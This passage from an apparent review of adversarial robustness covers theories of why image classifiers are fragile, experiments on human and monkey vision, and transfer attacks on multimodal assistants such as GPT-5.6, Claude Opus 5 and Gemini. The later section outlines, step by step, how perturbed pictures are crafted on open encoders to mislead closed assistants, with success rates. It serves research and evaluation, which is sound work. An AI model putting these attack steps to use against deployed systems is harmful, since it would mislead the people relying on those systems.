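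Real decision boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction. For test pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Most pictures came close to the prediction. One exception was an ImageNet picture of a panda. The rate of "miniature poodle" answers in noise predicted that error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found it at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a different wrong answer at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

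If this account is right, a network that makes fewer errors in noise should also resist attacks better. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy pictures moderately improved robustness to attacks, and that adversarial training made networks more accurate in noise. Several defences that only masked the gradient didn't improve accuracy in noise. The noise has to be heavy, though. Training on random perturbations within 8/255 didn't help in the experiment described earlier, whereas Ford and colleagues used noise with a σ of up to 0.4, or about 100/255. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits was an exception, since it became robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise.

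Accuracy in heavy noise is itself hard to achieve. With a σ of 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network learned to classify 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. The network had enough capacity to handle noise in its training pictures, which suggests that the training set was too small.

### Too few examples

Adversarial training shows the same gap. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all the training pictures correctly under attack. It classified only 47% of test pictures correctly under attack, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. The network could therefore represent a function that was robust near almost all of the 50,000 training pictures, but much of that robustness didn't carry over to new ones.

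An artificial example shows why robustness can take more data than accuracy. Each input is a list of 3,072 numbers. One class follows a hidden pattern of +1s and −1s, the other follows the reverse pattern, and bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 4 is added to every number. A simple classifier computes a weighted sum of the input, using the numbers from a single labelled example of the first class as the weights. It gets about 99.9% of new inputs right, but an attacker who can change each number by 0.5 cuts its accuracy to about 2%. If the weights are instead the average of ten labelled examples, accuracy under the same attack is above 99%.

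With one training example, the weights consist mostly of noise. On a new input, the noisy parts of the weights largely cancel out, so the faint pattern determines the answer. They don't cancel out under attack, because the attacker gains from the size of every weight, whether it reflects the pattern or the noise. A shortage of data can therefore explain the small lead, which the linear account did not.

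Schmidt and colleagues proved a general version. If the noise grows with the dimension at a suitable rate, one example is still enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, but the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to ε²√D. No learning method can reduce that number by more than a factor of about log D, because a few examples give so little information about each number in the pattern that an attacker can cancel all of it within the budget. One perturbation per class then fools any classifier trained on those examples, so in this setting adversarial examples transfer between designs and training methods.

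The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs in which every number is +1 or −1 and the noise flips some of them. A classifier can then undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each altered number back to +1 or −1. One example is again enough for robustness. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of digits it needed for robust accuracy. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

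On this account, more data should make networks more robust. Results on house-number photographs, with more than 600,000 available for training, fit this prediction, since ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer pictures than robust accuracy did. The later success of synthetic pictures on CIFAR-10 fits it too. But the formula fitted to those results levels off near 90%, so a shortage of data may not be the whole cause. We can't use the theorem to settle this for photographs, because nobody knows how much noise, in the theorem's sense, they contain.

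### Too few parameters

A network may also be too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on how steep a network must be. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is its steepest slope, the most that its output can change per unit of L2 distance. If a network with p parameters fits n training examples of dimension D more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

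L ≥ √(nD/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but L, the model's maximum slope, is then around √D, where D is the input dimension. Keeping L constant as D grows takes about nD parameters.

The proof uses a counting argument. If the data satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, a function with a gentle slope takes nearly the same value on most high-dimensional inputs. Such a function is therefore unlikely to match n noisy labels, with probability at most about e^(−nD/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so for at least one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nD/L². Rearranging this gives the bound.

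Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real data, an exercise they called highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixel values with a smaller "effective" dimension, because real pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. They estimated that the law then requires one to ten million parameters for handwritten digits. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million. For ImageNet, the estimate is 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to one billion.

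Later work changed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) dropped the condition on the data and obtained the weaker bound √(n/p). It also showed that a function that fits arbitrary data may have to become steep, however many parameters it has, if the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension from squared error to the losses common in classification.

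The law sets a minimum number of parameters for a robust network, but a network that meets it can still be fragile. For the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 pictures, the minimum is only about 150 million parameters, even when calculated from the full pixel count. The earlier record holder had 267 million and reached a robust accuracy of about 71%, though its training also used many synthetic pictures, which raise the minimum if the network fits them as closely. The law applies only to networks that fit noise in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early can avoid fitting the noise, as it would have for Nakkiran's network on black and white pictures.

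The theorems on data and parameters are relevant to a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, predicted that no realistic amount of computing power would remove such flaws from learned functions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that classifying every perturbed picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. The theorems support his guess that more of both is needed, at least in simplified settings. They don't settle whether adversarial training would then work, because a lower bound can't show that any particular amount is enough.

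### Regions that are too large

Salvatore and colleagues looked at all the pictures that a network would confidently call a cat, including those that no camera would ever take. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class c and define it as

{ x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

They sample from it by starting with random noise and following the gradient that raises the probability of the class until that probability passes 0.9. They then estimate how many directions the samples vary in. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is the square of the sum of the variances along the main directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals 1 if the samples vary along a single line and D if they vary equally in every direction.

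For the standard WideResNet-28-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072. Natural pictures of one class had a ratio of about 10, while another measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. An ordinary ImageNet network had a ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural pictures. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set which spreads this widely must come close to every picture, so a picture of a dog always has a picture nearby that the network labels "cat".

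They support the argument with a toy model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions. Its expected squared distance from a random point is

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small and about 50 when the ellipsoid has full dimension. That is a large drop, but it doesn't get near the size of an attack. The longest perturbation within the standard budget has a squared length of about 3. So the toy model shows that larger sets are closer, without showing that they are close enough.

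The evidence from real networks is a correlation across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had manifolds that had fewer dimensions and were further from random starting points. The manifolds of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples for horses, dogs and deer, whose ratios were between 80 and 140, looked like those animals, while samples from less robust networks generally looked like noise. But a network with 43% robust accuracy had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs, so a network can become considerably more robust while some of its manifolds remain very large.

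The sampling method probably produces part of this correlation. On a fragile network, the search barely has to change the noise before the network is confident, so the samples stay close to random noise, which varies evenly in all directions. On a robust network, the search has to change the picture much more, and the samples end up sharing some structure. The participation ratio is therefore partly another measure of how easily small changes alter the network's output, and it would fall as robustness rises even if the size of the manifold had no effect on robustness.

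CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues took all pictures whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6. Natural pictures reach about 0.3 for simple captions, and noise reaches about 0.25. The participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and it was just as high for a string of random letters. Since a meaningless caption gives the same result, the high dimension doesn't come from a rich or muddled concept of a bedroom, and it is a poor guide to what CLIP knows about bedrooms. The threshold is also twice what natural pictures usually reach, so the set probably leaves out nearly all real photographs of bedrooms.

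Salvatore and colleagues think that training could reduce the manifold's dimension and so make the network less fragile. They haven't yet tested this by shrinking a network's manifold directly. Until someone does, we can't tell whether a large manifold is a cause or a symptom of fragility.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition is a way for a network to store more features than it has room for. "Feature" here means a property that the network represents internally, such as the presence of fur, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the list of numbers that a layer computes. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap. When the network reads feature j from the layer's output h, it gets

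vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the v's are the directions, the a's are how strongly each feature is present, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. It usually stays small, because an ordinary picture activates only a few features at a time. But suppose 1,000 features each overlap with "fur" by 0.05. An attacker who changes each of them by only 0.02, always in the helpful direction, raises the reading for fur by 1.

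Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when the features are rarer, so Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often the features occurred. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Arora and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that vulnerability rose more than threefold in the original 2022 version of this experiment. Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial training reduced superposition.

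In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only the reverse effect, that of robustness on superposition, because nobody has a method for changing superposition directly. They compared ImageNet networks with different amounts of adversarial training, using sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the layers of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. The theory of non-robust features offers another explanation, although they know of none. A network that has stopped using thousands of fragile patterns has fewer features to store, so its layers would be easier to rebuild whether or not crowding had made the network fragile.

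Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation would best exploit the interference in a small linear network with more classes than hidden units. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the prediction, where 1 is a perfect match and random perturbations scored 0. This is weaker evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability than it looks, because the same formula gives the best attack on any linear network, crowded or not, and PGD should find it. Arora and colleagues likewise judge that an attack formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the cause.

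Their result on transfer is more informative. As the networks' internal arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the data shape those arrangements, so networks trained on similar data should share weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues also put a narrow layer before the output of image classifiers and found that attacks had the structure their theory predicts. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

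Crowding at the output layer can't be necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The standard WideResNet-28-10 sorts images into ten classes using 640 numbers, so the classes have ample room, but it still has 0% robust accuracy. Crowding in earlier layers could still contribute. If it does, removing the vulnerability would mean storing fewer features or building wider networks, which would help explain why robust networks lose clean accuracy and need to be large.

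### Telling the causes apart

Most of these accounts are compatible with non-robust features. The geometric argument relates the distance to the nearest error to the number of errors, whether those errors come from fragile patterns or something else. Gorton and Lewis think superposition also explains the experiment with mislabelled pictures, because a perturbation would activate combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

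A shortage of data can create non-robust features. In the example with 3,072 noisy numbers, the weighted sum learned from a single training example predicts the class very well, but a small perturbation reverses it, so it is a useful, non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. The signs of that perturbation match the hidden pattern at about 60% of the positions, so a new classifier that learned only those signs would get more than 99% of ordinary inputs right. A lack of data may therefore still explain why one network was fragile, even when a second network learns something true from the perturbations that fooled the first.

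The accounts disagree about what more data would achieve. In the toy case with one strong clue and 900 weak ones, making the classifier robust lowers its accuracy however many examples it sees. In the example with the hidden pattern, ten examples are enough for both robustness and accuracy. Adversarial training on ever more real pictures would show which case photographs resemble. If the clean accuracy of robust networks caught up with that of ordinary ones, a shortage of data would explain the trade-off. If a gap remained despite more pictures and larger networks, useful but fragile patterns would be the better explanation. The existing results with synthetic pictures can't settle this, because generated pictures differ from real ones in ways that themselves limit robust accuracy.

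To test the other two causes, one would have to change them directly. One could train a network to be unsure about noise, which should shrink its perceptual manifolds, and then attack ordinary pictures. If robust accuracy stayed near zero, the size of the manifolds would be a symptom rather than a cause. For superposition, one would keep the pictures and the clean accuracy fixed and vary only how crowded the layers are. Stevinson and colleagues' narrow layer comes closest, but it controls crowding in only one layer.

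## Whether human vision has the same weakness

The definition of an adversarial example uses human vision as the standard, but human vision may have weaknesses of its own. If it withstands every small perturbation, then robust recognition is possible and image networks lack something that brains have. If people have undiscovered weaknesses, then a good enough search could find a small change to a picture of a cat that makes someone misidentify it, even though they know what a cat looks like.

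To test people, researchers make perturbations on a substitute network and rely on them to transfer to human vision, because nobody can compute a gradient through a brain. Researchers can't estimate the gradient from a person's answers either, because a change to a single pixel value is too small to see and wouldn't change the answer.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds. A burst of random patterns followed each picture to cut short the brain's processing, and participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People with more time generally still recognised the original content, so it could serve as the correct answer. The experimenters made each perturbation on ten ImageNet networks at once, because examples that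 fool many networks transfer better. They also gave the networks an extra layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. The perturbation limit was 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, so the changes were visible.

Any visible noise could cause mistakes, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures with the same perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the amount of noise the same but breaks its match with the picture, and the flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks less than 1.5% of the time. People were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one in 61 of 91 comparisons, each covering one person and one pair of classes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage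 points in what appear to be the same data.

In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, participants might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

### Comparisons without a time limit

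Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the perturbation budget to between 2 and 16 steps out of 255. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, each perturbed towards a different wrong class. For example, one version of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose which omelette looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Because the same two pictures appeared with both questions, a general preference for the sharper or cleaner one couldn't explain the result.

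People chose the version that the networks favoured 55 to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even a budget of two steps had a measurable effect, with people choosing that version 52% of the time. A network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. This comparison is fairer than most because the attack had no direct access to either the people or that network. It still favours the people somewhat, since networks resemble one another more than they resemble a brain.

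A bias of two points is a much weaker effect than mistaking an omelette for a cat. When participants classified single perturbed pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. At 32 steps, 50 people with unlimited time confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of trials, compared with 8.9% for the control pictures. That gap is similar to the gap for brief glimpses, which makes it less clear that extra time protects people. Veerabadran and colleagues caution that perturbations of this size may simply cover up parts of the animal that people need to see.

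Other experiments have tested whether people can guess the labels that networks give to adversarial images, including pictures that look like television static. Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can, and took this as a sign that people and networks use some of the same features. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that participants were making educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour. Agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Even if people can guess a network's label, this doesn't show that the image fools them.

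### Perturbations made on robust networks

Perturbations affect people much more when the substitute is an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) made perturbations on four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They recruited 119 people online, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal classes. The main tests used perturbations with an L2 length of up to 30. They estimate that random perturbations of that length don't disturb human recognition, and that two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart.

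Perturbations from the ordinary network had hardly any effect on people. When perturbations of length 30 came from the network trained at a budget of 3, people failed to name the original class about 90% of the time. Random guessing among nine classes would miss it 89% of the time, so people had practically stopped seeing the original animal. When the search aimed for a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a picture of the target class, with the change limited to the same length, had no such effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

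A perturbation of length 30 is small compared with 130 but large compared with those used to attack networks. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, it changes each pixel value by about 20 out of 255. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows a length of at most 6.1. Even with the most effective of the four networks, perturbations had to reach a length of about 9 before people chose the target class more than 10% of the time.

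Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, point out that an attacker allowed to make changes of length above about 20 can change people's answers just by pasting in another object. By a rough calculation, this is because replacing 5% of one picture with part of another moves it by about 30 if the two pictures are 130 apart. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a patch of about 52 by 52, which is larger than an entire CIFAR-10 picture.

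Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations did more than pasting in an object would, because a small dog in the corner wouldn't hide a large cat. But nearly everyone stopped seeing the original animal, and looking longer didn't bring it back, so it is hard to say that people made a mistake. The picture may have become a picture of something else. The experiment still shows that a carefully chosen perturbation can change what people see when random noise of the same size doesn't, so human vision also has a large gap between average and worst case.

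Gaziv and colleagues also tested the perturbations on a second adversarially trained network, which had the same design but different random starting parameters. In this rough comparison, people typically needed perturbations about twice as large as the network did for their answers to change at the same rate. Some of that difference could arise because the two networks are more alike than a network and a person are.

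### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

Guo and colleagues attacked individual recording sites in a monkey's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Their procedure was a loop:

1. Fit an adversarially trained network to the responses recorded so far.
2. Use PGD on this network to find perturbations that should change each site's response as much as possible.
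3. Show the original and perturbed pictures to the monkey and record the real responses.
4. Add these to the data and repeat the next day, for six days in all.

Guo and colleagues compared brain and network by dividing each change in response by the site's normal variation across unaltered pictures. By this measure, the monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the corresponding units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the monkey and the adversarially trained networks could be larger, because the search had full access to the networks but only to a substitute for the monkey's brain. At the smallest perturbation length, the measured effect on the brain grew 2.7-fold between the second and the sixth day as the substitute improved.

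That smallest length was 1, and people could tell the original and perturbed pictures apart in only 51% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. At an average length of 4, a picture from a class that normally produced a weak response at a site produced a response as strong as the site's preferred class did. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) extended this to small groups of sites in three monkeys. Nearly imperceptible changes could strongly raise the activity of a chosen site while leaving its neighbours mostly unaffected, although the measured effects were smaller than the paper's model predicted.

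An animal's perception may be stable even if its individual neurons are sensitive. The monkeys in these experiments only had to look at the pictures, so nobody knows whether they misidentified what they saw. Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why perception appears stable when neurons are so sensitive. Recognition in primates may be less robust than it seems, or the brain may correct the errors of single neurons by combining signals from many neurons.

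### Whether more human-like networks are more robust

If human vision is robust because of how it represents pictures, networks that process pictures more as people do should also be more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 144 ImageNet networks. They took each network's scores on 105 benchmarks of three kinds. Neural benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from visual cortex, behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's, and engineering benchmarks measure its accuracy on tasks such as classifying distorted pictures. Hoak and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on every network, allowing only very small changes to each picture because larger ones would have reduced most networks' accuracy to zero.

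The table gives the share of the variation in robust accuracy that each group's average score accounts for:

| Benchmarks | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Resemblance to people is therefore only very weakly related to robustness, at least when averaged over many benchmarks. The numbers on the right may shrink partly because many of these networks probably score close to zero at 1/255, which leaves little variation between them. Some individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with robustness. In the first version of the study (2025), which covered 118 networks, those that classified objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted tended to be more robust. With more than a hundred benchmarks, though, some would correlate with robustness by chance,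 and the networks differ in many other ways.

Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven networks built to imitate the first stage of visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on the networks' altered or masked gradients. They suspect that earlier work, which reported that these networks were more robust, overestimated their robustness, as happened with many other defences.

Adversarially robust networks do not necessarily categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed, where one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each network agreed with people on 48.6 to 51.3% of the pictures generated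 to make it disagree with another network, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

The average of 50% follows from the design, because when two networks always give opposite answers, every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. One network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did. The results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. However, the search had looked only for pictures that networks disagree on, not for pictures that people disagree on.

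### Robust, or only hard to attack

Elsayed and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why their pictures fooled hurried people but generally not unhurried ones. Feedback connections in the brain may make people robust when they have enough time. Alternatively, unhurried people may be just as vulnerable, but attacks made on networks without feedback connections may fail to find their weaknesses.

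Testing a network with adversarial examples made for a different network can make it look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network looked most robust against examples from an ordinary network, less robust against those from another robust network, and least robust under direct attack. Only the first two kinds of test are possible on a person. People also appeared very robust to perturbations from an ordinary network and much less robust to those from a robust one. Each person could also have weak points that few others share, since Nakkiran found adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. Reznik and colleagues note that experiments can hardly detect such weak points because it is so difficult to target an individual observer directly.

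Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the geometric argument about errors in noise should apply to any classifier, human or machine. It therefore seems to imply that people have the same weakness, but it doesn't show how close their weak points are. Noise with an L2 length of 30 on an ImageNet picture has a standard deviation of about 0.077 per value. If people misjudged just one in a million noisy copies, a flat decision boundary would lie only 0.37 from the original, yet Guo and colleagues' viewers couldn't reliably detect a perturbation of length 1. So either people err even more rarely in such noise, or their decision boundaries are far from flat.

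The evidence that human vision really is robust comes from small perturbations. Perturbations large enough to reduce ordinary networks' accuracy to 0% have shifted people's choices by only a few percentage points when people viewed photographs of ordinary size without time pressure. On the tiny CIFAR-10 images, some attacks on robust networks changed what people saw while staying within the standard limit on perturbation size, but for most images they didn't.

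The usual test is also biased in people's favour. Researchers pick changes that people can't see or can easily ignore, and check whether networks ignore them too. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people scored above 93% on pictures covered with geometric patterns, but the experimenters had chosen the patterns because they fooled networks. A fair test would also include changes chosen for their effect on people.

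Good evidence shows that people are far more robust than ordinary networks to barely visible perturbations. Whether they are more robust than the best adversarially trained networks is still open, because the twofold difference that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo measured could reflect an imperfect substitute model. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating their six-day loop with people's answers in place of neural recordings. If smaller perturbations changed those answers in each successive round, human robustness would look more like that of a defence that nobody has yet attacked properly.

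## Whether more data, larger models or superhuman skill remove the weakness

The networks in most of these experiments are small and have learned little by current standards, so their weakness might disappear as models become more capable. FAR AI described this hope in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. A system that performs as well as people might have learned representations at least as good as theirs, in which case it should be no easier to fool than they are. Testing this requires systems that became capable through ordinary training, so the scaling law for adversarial training can't settle it, because every network behind that law was trained on attacks.

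### Larger models on unusual pictures

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Some learned from labels, some from captions, as CLIP did, and some, such as DINOv2, from pictures alone (self-supervised learning). Each model classified ImageNet pictures after six kinds of change: random shifts in colour or brightness, two families of geometric patterns laid over the picture, manipulations with objects from another photo collection, common corruptions such as noise, and artistic renditions of the same classes. The attack success rate, A, is the percentage of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change.

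Taken separately, ten times as many training pictures went with a success rate about 3 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one about 13 points lower. But the larger models had usually trained on more pictures too. A joint fit separates the two effects:

A = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(pictures) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

In this formula, ten times as much data lowers the success rate by less than half a point. Most of the apparent benefit of more data therefore came from the size of the models trained on it.

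The quality of the data also seems to matter. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures. Two models trained on about 155 times as many pictures came close to this rate but didn't match it. Many CLIP models were less robust than the size of their datasets would predict, perhaps because their pictures and captions came from the web with little selection. Still, a given CLIP design almost always became more robust with more data.

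The role of the training objective is less clear. The average success rate was 27.9% for models trained on captions, 28.4% for self-supervised models and 34.3% for models trained on labels. The paper's abstract ranks training objectives above scale, but its results section finds they have little effect. The results section is more convincing, because the averages don't adjust for model size and the group trained on labels includes small, older networks such as ResNet-50.

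The six changes, which the paper calls attacks, measure average-case robustness on unfamiliar pictures, because none of them came from a search for whatever would fool the particular model under test. Brief fine-tuning can also produce this kind of robustness. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned for three passes through the data, with a geometric pattern laid over half of the pictures, came about as close to human accuracy on such patterns as a DINOv2 model with more than three times as many parameters. Its robustness extended to new shapes and rotations of the pattern, but not to new colours.

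A network can also become more like a person in its shape bias without becoming robust. Researchers measure shape bias with pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and count how often a network names the shape. People mostly name the shape. A high score shows that a network relies more on shape than on texture in these pictures, but it doesn't limit how far thousands of faint changes can shift the network's answer. Hoak and colleagues found that networks that relied more on shape tended to be more robust, but they tested only tiny perturbations.

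### Perturbed pictures shown to multimodal assistants

Assistants such as GPT, Claude and Gemini know far more about the world than an ImageNet classifier does. In most such systems, a vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a language model reads these together with the user's text. The companies keep the parameters private, so attackers rely on transfer from encoders that anyone can download:

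1. Choose a source picture, such as a panda, and a target picture, such as a dog.
2. Run both through several open encoders.
3. Follow the gradient to change the source picture's pixels so that its lists of numbers move towards those of the target picture, while staying within the perturbation budget.
4. Repeat step 3, usually for 300 rounds, and then ask the assistant to describe the result.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five open models and a budget of 16/255. Their attack matches the pictures both as wholes and patch by patch. It also varies brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the perturbation depends less on the quirks of any one encoder. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave a similarity of at least 0.5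 out of 1 to the assistant's descriptions of the perturbed picture and the target picture. In August 2026, they tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five recent models and compared their attack with an earlier one:

| Model | Success rate, earlier attack | Success rate, new attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
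| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Tested with only the earlier attack, GPT-5.6 would have seemed about twice as hard to fool as it is. On the previous generation of commercial models, two still older attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Those rates also suggest that the judge rarely records a match by chance.

The failures can be complete. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows a perturbed panda that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described as a dog when queried through their ordinary web pages, and a pizza that all three described as elephants. These are selected examples, and a typical success is less clear-cut. The average similarity in the August tests was 0.54, just above the threshold. However, the success rates don't count cases in which an assistant misses the panda but doesn't mention a dog.

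The budget is also four times the usual one for ImageNet, so the changes may be visible. But people made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues showed them pictures perturbed by up to 16 steps. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the attackers had no access to the internals of either the people or the assistants. The assistants are still at a disadvantage, since their encoders probably resemble the open encoders much more than a human visual system does.

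Newer models do somewhat better against a fixed attack. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports that one existing attack's success rate fell from 66% of pictures with GPT-4.1 to 34% with GPT-5-mini, and from 53% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 42% with Gemini 3 Flash. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models. But attacks improve too. In May 2026, Yuan, Mao and colleagues reported a 44.5% success rate on GPT-5.4 in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. By October, Jia and colleagues had reached 67.2% on the same model.

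The success rate of the same attack changed only modestly with the latest generation of models. It fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to between 56% and 61% on the three GPT-5.6 models, and from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Size made even less difference within one family of open models. Jia and colleagues fooled the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL 82.1% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter version 82.3% of the time. Differences between families were much larger. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 80.6% of pictures with Qwen3-VL-8B but only 28.0% with Gemma-3-27B. Letting closed models reason before answering hardly changed the results. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the visual information before any reasoning starts. If so, a larger language model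 can't help much, however much it has learned about pandas, because the numbers it receives for a panda are like those for a dog.

These perturbations also depend on what encoders have in common. Yuan and colleagues' attack used three open encoders and succeeded on 44.5% of pictures against GPT-5.4, 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash. With a single encoder, the rates fell to 6%, 23% and 14%. This fits the idea that attacks transfer through patterns that many networks learn from similar data. An attack with direct access to an assistant's gradient would probably succeed more often.

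### A superhuman Go program and a weak opponent

Vision may simply be the weakest part of these assistants. The board game Go is a useful further test because machines play it far better than people. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

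KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

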